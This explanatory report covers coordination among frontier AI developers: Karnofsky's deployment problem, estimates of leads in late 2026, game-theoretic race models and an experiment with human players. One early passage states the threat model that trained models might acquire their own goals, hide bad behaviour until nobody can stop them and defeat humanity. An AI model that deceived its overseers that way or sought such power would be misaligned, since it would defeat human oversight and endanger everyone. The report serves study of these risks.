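# Coordinating on AI Risk: Slowing Down Without Losing the Lead, and Sharing Alignment Research Without Speeding Up Rivals

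## The problem: moving too fast, moving too slowly, and where alignment research comes in

Coordination on AI risk is the effort by companies and governments building advanced AI to limit its dangers while they compete with one another. The most important competitors are frontier developers, the companies or state projects whose AI models are among the most capable. In late 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai some months behind. A model's capabilities are whatever it can do, from writing software to breaking into a computer network, whether or not its developer wants it to.

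Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its answers score well, but a model can score well in ways its developer never intended. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. "Safety research" is broader and also includes testing, safeguards against misuse, and verification (checking that a rival keeps an agreement). The weights also matter for competition, because anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and sell access.

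If one company reaches a level of AI capability in March and its closest rival reaches it in June, the first company has a three-month lead. Companies want a lead for revenue and governments want one for security, but a developer worried about AI risk can also use it to make time for alignment research and testing. A developer six months ahead can spend some of those months on this work and still be first. It may want to slow down because it might otherwise build something it cannot control, but also want to stay ahead because whoever overtakes it may be less careful. The worry about control grows if AI systems begin to do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement).

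### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the name "deployment problem" to the question of what people should do when they are close to developing extremely powerful and perhaps dangerous AI. Racing forward might cause a global catastrophe, but moving too slowly might just give someone less cautious time to cause one. Even if they build a system that is both powerful and safe, others may still be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger every racer.

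The argument rests on some strong premises. Karnofsky assumed that AI able to automate scientific and technological research could arrive this century, and that such systems might acquire goals of their own and defeat humanity unless developers made a special effort to prevent it. He also assumed that the danger would be hard to see, because training bad behaviour out of a model may teach it to hide that behaviour until nobody can stop it. Much of the argument depends on this last premise. If everyone could see the danger, self-interest alone would slow most developers down, but when the evidence is ambiguous, a developer can look at the same test results as its rivals and conclude that it is safe to go on. Karnofsky added that a model safe enough to sell might be far from safe enough to rule out catastrophe, so commercial pressure would not make models safe enough. Even if alignment turned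 out to be fairly easy, adding about 10% to the effort of building a powerful system, he still found the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip that extra work.

A cautious developer might still build such systems to help contain incautious developers. Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would, at every point, have enough combined power to stop the others from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from doing catastrophic harm. This may itself require powerful AI, and if the cautious developers all abstained, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. But any developer can use this reasoning to justify going faster, since few think of themselves as reckless. Karnofsky acknowledged that a developer will find it easy to believe that its own systems are safer than other people's.

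The essay listed six things that cautious actors could do. They could put far more work into alignment than commercial success requires, and they could measure and demonstrate how dangerous their systems are. They could make deals to avoid racing, from shared safety work to a merger, though antitrust law would limit how they could structure these deals. States could eventually monitor for dangerous projects around the world and stop them. Developers with safe systems could deploy them defensively, for example by finding and patching security holes before somebody else's unsafe system exploits them. Finally, cautious actors could share information selectively, with some findings going to everyone, some only to other careful actors, and some to nobody.

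Karnofsky would share safety techniques that have worked as widely as possible, along with the general case that AI is dangerous, since even an incautious developer might adopt a technique that requires little sacrifice. Demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous the newest systems are call for more care. They can persuade a government or a rival to slow down, but they can also spur an incautious developer to race harder and show it which abilities to aim for. The weights of a powerful model, and code that would let an intruder deploy it, should not be shared with anyone. A thief who copies the weights effectively has the whole system without paying to train it, and may lack the original developer's scruples. Karnofsky thought that keeping the weights from a determined state would take much better security than a commercial company normally needs. He expected many cases to fall between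 these groups, and advised companies to practise deciding case by case instead of publishing everything, as a university might, or publishing nothing, as a business built on trade secrets might.

In an earlier and more detailed essay, Karnofsky applied the idea to a "nearcast", a scenario in which the decisive events happen in a world much like the present one. An imagined AI company, "Magma", has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Magma must weigh "action risk", the chance that its own system causes a disaster, against "inaction risk", the chance that someone else's does. While it works on alignment, Magma guards its weights, explores deals with competitors and produces what he calls public goods, which are evidence about how large the danger is and methods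 that other developers can use to reduce it.

Alongside Magma, the essay imagined "IAIA", an international AI agency that could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body. IAIA tracks the major AI projects, presses them to take adequate safety measures and passes on the public goods that Magma and others produce. Both Magma and IAIA have to practise selective sharing. The essay proposed that they sometimes share dual-use findings, which help with both safety and capability, with other cautious developers but not the public. To do this, a company would need legal arrangements for sharing with trusted competitors, and internal rules that hold back news of exciting new capabilities.

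The scenario makes the job easier than it would be in practice by assuming that Magma and IAIA are both well-intentioned and that each believes this of the other. The essay leaves open how they would decide which other developers are cautious. They would need to decide this in order to share the most sensitive safety findings only with cautious developers.

### Time, lead and the cost of sharing

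Together, the two essays imply that safety research needs time, which a developer can get either by giving up some of its lead or by agreeing with its rivals that they will all slow down. They also imply that sharing the research may shrink the lead, which would leave less time for further research.

Suppose a developer leads by L months, gives up S months of progress to do safety work, and publishes findings that save its closest rival C months. If the rival otherwise keeps its pace, the developer stays ahead only if S + C is less than L. For example, a company with a six-month lead that spends three months on safety and saves its rival two months by publishing has one month left. An agreement to slow down equally would keep S from reducing the lead, but each side must be able to check that the other is really slowing down.

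This calculation leaves out the reason for sharing. A rival that adopts published safety methods is less dangerous when it catches up, so a developer might sensibly accept a smaller lead in exchange. Secrecy protects the lead, but it leaves the rival to work out alignment alone or skip it. Whether a finding is worth publishing depends on how much safer it makes the rival for each month it saves them, which varies greatly with the kind of information.

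Progress information is about how far along a developer is, and includes the test scores of an unreleased model, the size of a training run, and the date of the next release. A rival can use it to judge how much to hurry, but not to learn how to build anything. Safety information is about how to make models safe, and includes training methods that reduce deception, tests that detect it, and records of what went wrong. Capability information is about how to make models more capable, and includes training code, data recipes, and the weights, which are its most complete form. Karnofsky's scheme roughly amounts to publishing safety information, showing progress information to selected parties, and locking up capability information.

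Karnofsky expected information about the size of the risk to overlap with information about how powerful AI systems are getting. For example, a report that a model broke into a test network is evidence of both the danger and the model's abilities. He also expected knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI to overlap with knowledge of how to produce powerful AI, because some research helps with both.

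### Who is ahead in late 2026

How much time a careful leader could take depends on the size of its lead, and the leads between the top companies are small. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a mid-November ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The order changes with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but rated it poor at software engineering.

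The two companies were about as close before the November releases. OpenAI's best model scored 166 and Anthropic's 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, had found in May that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. At that rate, two points equal about one month, which is less than the variation between tests.

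Open-weight models are further back, though how far is disputed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer.

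Other estimates are mostly larger. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested the Chinese model in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, to be about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

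Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October with harder, mostly private tests, the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or by accident, to questions they have already seen. If so, private tests measure the lead more accurately, and the three-month figure is too low.

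The gap is also wider in some of the fields that worry governments most. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes, tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 known software flaws to exploit, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

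In the nearcast, Magma had at least six months before anyone else could deploy a comparable system. No company in late 2026 has shown that long a lead over its closest competitor; judging by public models, Anthropic and OpenAI are perhaps a month apart. As a group, though, the leading American companies are about six months ahead of the open-weight models that anyone can download. If one of these companies slowed down alone, it would soon fall behind the others, but if they all slowed down together, they could spend several months before the best open-weight models caught up.

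## How competition lowers safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that pressure to avoid being overtaken could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if everyone took more care, but each one gains by taking less. Each company faces a safety-performance trade-off, the choice between spending time and resources on safety and spending them on getting ahead. Game theorists and economists have modelled how competition shifts that choice, and two researchers have tested this effect with human players.

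### A race in which teams can cut corners

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between zero and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

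A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team dislikes a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader always wins, and its level of safety is:

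s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The formula comes from the second team's choice. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value to the second team of a rival's success. Overtaking is better for the second team if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest level of safety at which the second team has no reason to overtake it.

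With a small lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team would overtake, because winning with a safety of just under 0.4 would give it a payoff of almost 0.4, against 0.25 for letting the leader win. With a large lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Enmity matters as much as the lead. If it rises to 1, even the large lead leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and if it falls to 0.1, the small lead is enough for complete safety.

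A developer that gives up more than its lead for safety will fall behind if its rival keeps its pace regardless. In this model, the rival does so only at an enmity of 1, and the leader then gives up exactly its lead. At lower enmity, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than win carelessly itself.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the model puts the average chance of disaster at 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42%. The danger also falls when capabilities vary more widely, since cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. Armstrong and colleagues thought that little could be done about the variation in capabilities, which depends mostly on the technology,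 but that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how many months of lead a capability gap of 0.1 represents. They also depend on what the teams know about each other's positions. The more useful result is that a leader's safety depends on its lead over its closest rival and on how badly each side wants the other to lose. By that reasoning, a company one month ahead of its closest competitor has little room for caution, even if everyone else is far behind.

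### More companies, fewer resources each

In the Armstrong model, luck determines a team's capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

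If more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This may be why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions of dollars building it.

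The same threshold affects policy on computing power. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the threshold the market is on. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Dziuda therefore suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In a market of two or three companies, a blanket restriction on chips could increase the risk.

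*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. They all settle on the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. If this model is closer to how AI companies behave, merging five companies into three would help less than restraining the most reckless one. In both models, moving from one developer to two creates a danger that a single developer would not face.

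### How much of the risk comes from racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule, and why. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three.

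Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down also adds risk, because the world spends more months with each dangerous system in use. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add risk, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

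Gan's main inputs are assumed, not measured. Two come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that racing developers spend half of it on capability research, and that the commercial prize for winning makes up half of the industry's final value.

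The model then works out how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, where 1% is about one percentage point of catastrophe risk when the risk is small. Under a common rule the figure is 0.25%, which is simply the cost of waiting a month for the same profits. Racing adds two further parts:

- Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. This adds 0.5%.
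- A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to take the prize from its rivals. This adds 7.5%.

Together these come to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule. A racing developer therefore turns down delays that would make all three much safer. Gan calculated the outcome under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
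|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

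Removing the contest for the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. That share depends on the order of the changes. If each developer first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the danger that developers don't count becomes the larger cause.

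One developer slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the pace of the rule, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful, finding that rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to going slower. Rivals also slow down in Gan's scenario, but too little for a company to rely on.

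Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast developers go. In the model, the race continues at the same pace because each developer still gains just as much from going faster. Audits could still reduce risk by making developers use more of their computing power for safety. If each raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but developers would also raise the share for capability research to 75%, leaving none for customers.

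A less expected result is that publishing capability research could slow development. If every developer published its findings immediately, each one's research would advance all of them equally. With no lead to win, each developer would have to take into account all the danger its work added, and the three would slow to the pace of the common rule. This works only if publication is complete and immediate, which limits the apparent conflict with Karnofsky's advice to lock up capability information. Gan notes that a delay would restore part of the head start, that private research would restore the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would read the findings too.

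These results partly assume that the contest is important, because Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research and then chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes them spend that much. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for developers to race this hard, but does not measure how hard they are racing now.

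### People playing the race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online between 2024 and 2025 and paired them to play companies in a technology race. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

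In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

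Only the winner, or both players in a tie, risked a setback, which wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time would have a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

The researchers also built an evolutionary version of the game, in which players copy the strategies of those who earn more instead of working out the best one. One strategy always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and two repeat the rival's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. When the choice of whom to copy depends strongly on earnings, always playing Unsafe spreads furthest at a maximum risk of 10%, opening with Unsafe and then repeating the rival's moves spreads furthest at 60%, and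 opening with Safe and then repeating them spreads furthest at 90%. A high enough risk to the winner can therefore favor caution, although the cautious strategy that succeeds still answers an Unsafe move with another.

The human players were less sensitive to risk. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be safer than the 60% group and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

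The rules may explain part of this. Over nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. A severe penalty for playing Unsafe constantly therefore does little to prevent a single Unsafe move.

The title's finding, that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often, comes from an unplanned analysis. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely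 to choose Unsafe again.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe choices. In the main analysis, seeing the other player choose Unsafe roughly doubled the odds of doing the same, although the effect was weaker in the originally planned type of analysis (p = 0.057). The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's corner-cutting than that falling behind makes them reckless. It also leaves out the most worrying feature of AI races, which is that one side's recklessness could ruin both. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and people might act differently when the harm is shared.

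### Does the winner take everything?

Developers gain the most from racing when coming first is worth far more than coming second. Gan's results are very sensitive to how much a head start counts. In the baseline, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, so a long lead helps but doesn't guarantee a win. If a head start counted half as much, racing developers would use about 8% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. If it counted twice as much, they would use 95%, and the risk would rise to 81%.

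So far the AI market looks more like the milder case. The top companies are close together, and customers can switch when a better model comes out. No company has turned a short lead into a permanent one. Recursive self-improvement could change this, because a developer whose AI does its research might turn a one-month lead into a lead of several months. Governments may also see a military lead as decisive even if a commercial lead is not. Developers respond to the prize they expect, so believing that the winner will take everything can make them race even if that belief is false.

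A country that comes second might also benefit from the leader's work, according to the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). The study cites evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models and China on putting models into wide use. A country that concentrates on wide use loses less by arriving late, so it has less reason to race.

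*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines another option, in which companies commit to sharing any extraordinary profits from AI. When no company is clearly ahead, this commitment can in theory bring complete safety and leave every company better off on average. The gains from joining are largest when the race is most dangerous. In the Armstrong model's terms, sharing profits lowers enmity because each company benefits from its rivals' success. It would help less if rivals are competing for power instead of money.

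### Does safety always cost speed?

In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, the effect of safety work on speed varies. Testing a finished model for three months delays its release by three months, but a fix that takes a week causes almost no delay, and some alignment research makes models more useful. Abraham and colleagues also point out that rushed development might cause minor accidents, and that the public backlash could then stall progress. If developers expected this, some safety would be in their own interest, even in a race.

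More productive safety research can, however, lead developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when the same amount of safety research produces more knowledge, the danger falls, but developers speed up because the danger was one of their reasons to hold back. In most of the cases tested, the faster pace cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement in safety. Better alignment methods would still leave everyone safer in this model.

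### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Promises are unreliable in such a game because each side gains by breaking them. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side races only because it isn't sure the other will slow down. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other.

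Abraham and colleagues worked out when each game applies to two countries racing for AGI. Each chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

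(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.25. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If the added danger reduces each country's expected value by 1, each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 6 instead of the 7 they would get by holding back. If the danger reduces it by 3, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both bear the danger and the other has nothing to gain by staying slow. Tan's *The Suicide Region* presents a related model in which a shared catastrophe drops out of each side's calculation in this way, and both deploy early.

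*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by considering only two options, building superintelligent AI or not building it. If your rival has stopped, building it alone could bring victory or doom. Building is then worse than stopping if the probability of doom is higher than W / (W + D), where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad doom would be. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Since the heads of several AI companies take such risks seriously, the post argues that they should see the race as a stag hunt, in which each side does best to stop if the other does. One reader objected that leaders might value victory more highly than this assumes, since superintelligent AI could save them from ageing and death.

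The thresholds also depend on what each side believes. If one country puts the chance of doom at 20% and the other at 2%, and both think doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the first would stop if the second did, but the second would build regardless. Knowing this, the first would build too. Agreement about the size of the danger therefore matters as much as the danger itself, and is hard to reach while the evidence is ambiguous.

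Playing the game repeatedly can help, because each side can punish the other for racing. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if it also brings benefits in the meantime and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The incentive to cooperate therefore weakens if both sides come to think AGI is close. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, found that repetition made the rivalry between the United States and China worse, as did the prospect of new weapons and pre-emptive strikes. The simplest version of Root's model ends in mutual sabotage, and the study finds conditions for cooperation only after adding the shared risk of catastrophe.

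Even a high risk of catastrophe does not make every race a stag hunt. In Gan's scenario the risk is 75%, but a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would still fail, because each developer could gain by speeding up a little. In the forum post, developers choose between building and stopping, so breaking the agreement means taking on the whole risk of doom. A pacing agreement limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping them. A developer that breaks one adds only a little danger, which everyone shares, and keeps the head start for itself. Two sides that fear catastrophe might therefore keep an agreement to stop once each could verify that the other had stopped, but an agreement to slow down would probably also need penalties for exceeding the agreed pace.

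## What happens when rivals know how far along the others are

A developer decides how careful it can be partly by judging how close its rivals are. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, even if they learn nothing about each other's methods. The researchers called this result surprising.

A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has little reason to gamble by cutting corners. Doing so might win a race it would have lost, but it might also ruin one it would have won anyway. Gambling looks better once a team learns that it is weak, and if two teams learn that they are evenly matched, both are tempted to gamble.

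### Two opposite effects

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended the Armstrong model to find out when this result holds. In their version, two states race, and their capabilities are "unknown" (neither state knows even its own), "private" (each knows only its own) or "public" (each knows both).

Suppose first that luck plays no part. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, as in the previous section. When they are private, each state's safety is its own capability divided by (1 + enmity), because a strong state expects to win, so it can be careful.

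For example, let capabilities range from 0 to 1, with an enmity of 0.5 and a leader at 0.9. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. What happens when both states learn the truth depends on the rival:

- If the rival is at 0.8, the leader finds that it is only 0.1 ahead. Its safety drops to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%.
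- If the rival is at 0.3, the leader finds that it is 0.6 ahead. It can afford complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Which effect is larger on average depends on how widely capabilities vary. With an enmity of 0.5 and no luck, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| What the states know | Capabilities range from 0 to 1 | Capabilities range from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
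| Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 8% |
| Both | 42% | 16% |

When capabilities are private, so that each state knows only its own, the main danger is a weak winner. That requires both states to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as the range of possible capabilities widens. When capabilities are public, the main danger is a close race, which can happen between two strong states as easily as between two weak ones. If neither state knew even its own capability, the danger would never be greater than when capabilities are private, but this is little help in practice because a developer can test its own models.

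### How much a small lead matters

In the Armstrong model, the team with even a tiny advantage always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a number m that they call decisiveness. If one state's performance (its capability minus its safety) is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the race approaches the Armstrong model. Two evenly matched states each start with a 50% chance of winning. If one gives up a tenth of full safety, its chance rises to 52% at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

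The temptation to cut corners therefore depends on m. Two states that know they are tied each choose a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.2 at m = 20, 0.8 at m = 5, and complete at m = 4 or below. Disclosing a tie is dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race.

In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. As luck matters more, states that know they are equally capable quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability change more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks.

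Nobody has measured m for AI. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), argued that m would be high if developers could reach transformative AI by applying more computing power to known methods. Hiding performance would then reduce risk. If progress depends on finding new ideas, m would be lower and openness would be safer. The small, shifting leads seen so far suggest a modest m, but recursive self-improvement could raise it.

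The risk of disaster in the model also rises if the loser's technology can cause one too, as it could with AI, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In the unknown condition, if both sides' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, each side's safety falls by up to 45%.

### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with races from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up a race it seemed to have lost. But the Soviet Union never backed up the claim, and the US Air Force, believing it was far behind, built missiles faster. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

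When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, nobody could doubt its progress. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up, and the first American satellite went up four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

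The effort to build the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased funding.

These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety. Sputnik made the United States hurry, but a satellite launch could not cause a global disaster, so it is little evidence of whether a close race makes rivals accept the risk of one. Khrushchev's boast is also hard to classify as disclosure or secrecy, because he made a public claim but kept the real numbers secret. It does suggest that a rival may assume the worst when it hears an unproven claim.

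### When there is an agreement to keep

Secrecy looks worse when developers are trying to keep to an agreed pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk until the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, after which a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means both companies advance at speed g.

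If racing carries little risk, each company gains by racing whatever the other does, and pacing fails. If the risk is moderate, either racing or pacing can last. Each company keeps to the pace because the other would respond to cheating by racing, but this threat works only if the other company notices the cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay of L months between developing a model and deploying it, when the rival first sees it. A company that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of:

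L × (1 − g)

If the delay is six months and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, a cheater gains a lead equal to three months of racing. The lead lasts because the rival, once it starts racing too, can only match the cheater's speed. Cutting the delay to one month reduces the lead to about two weeks.

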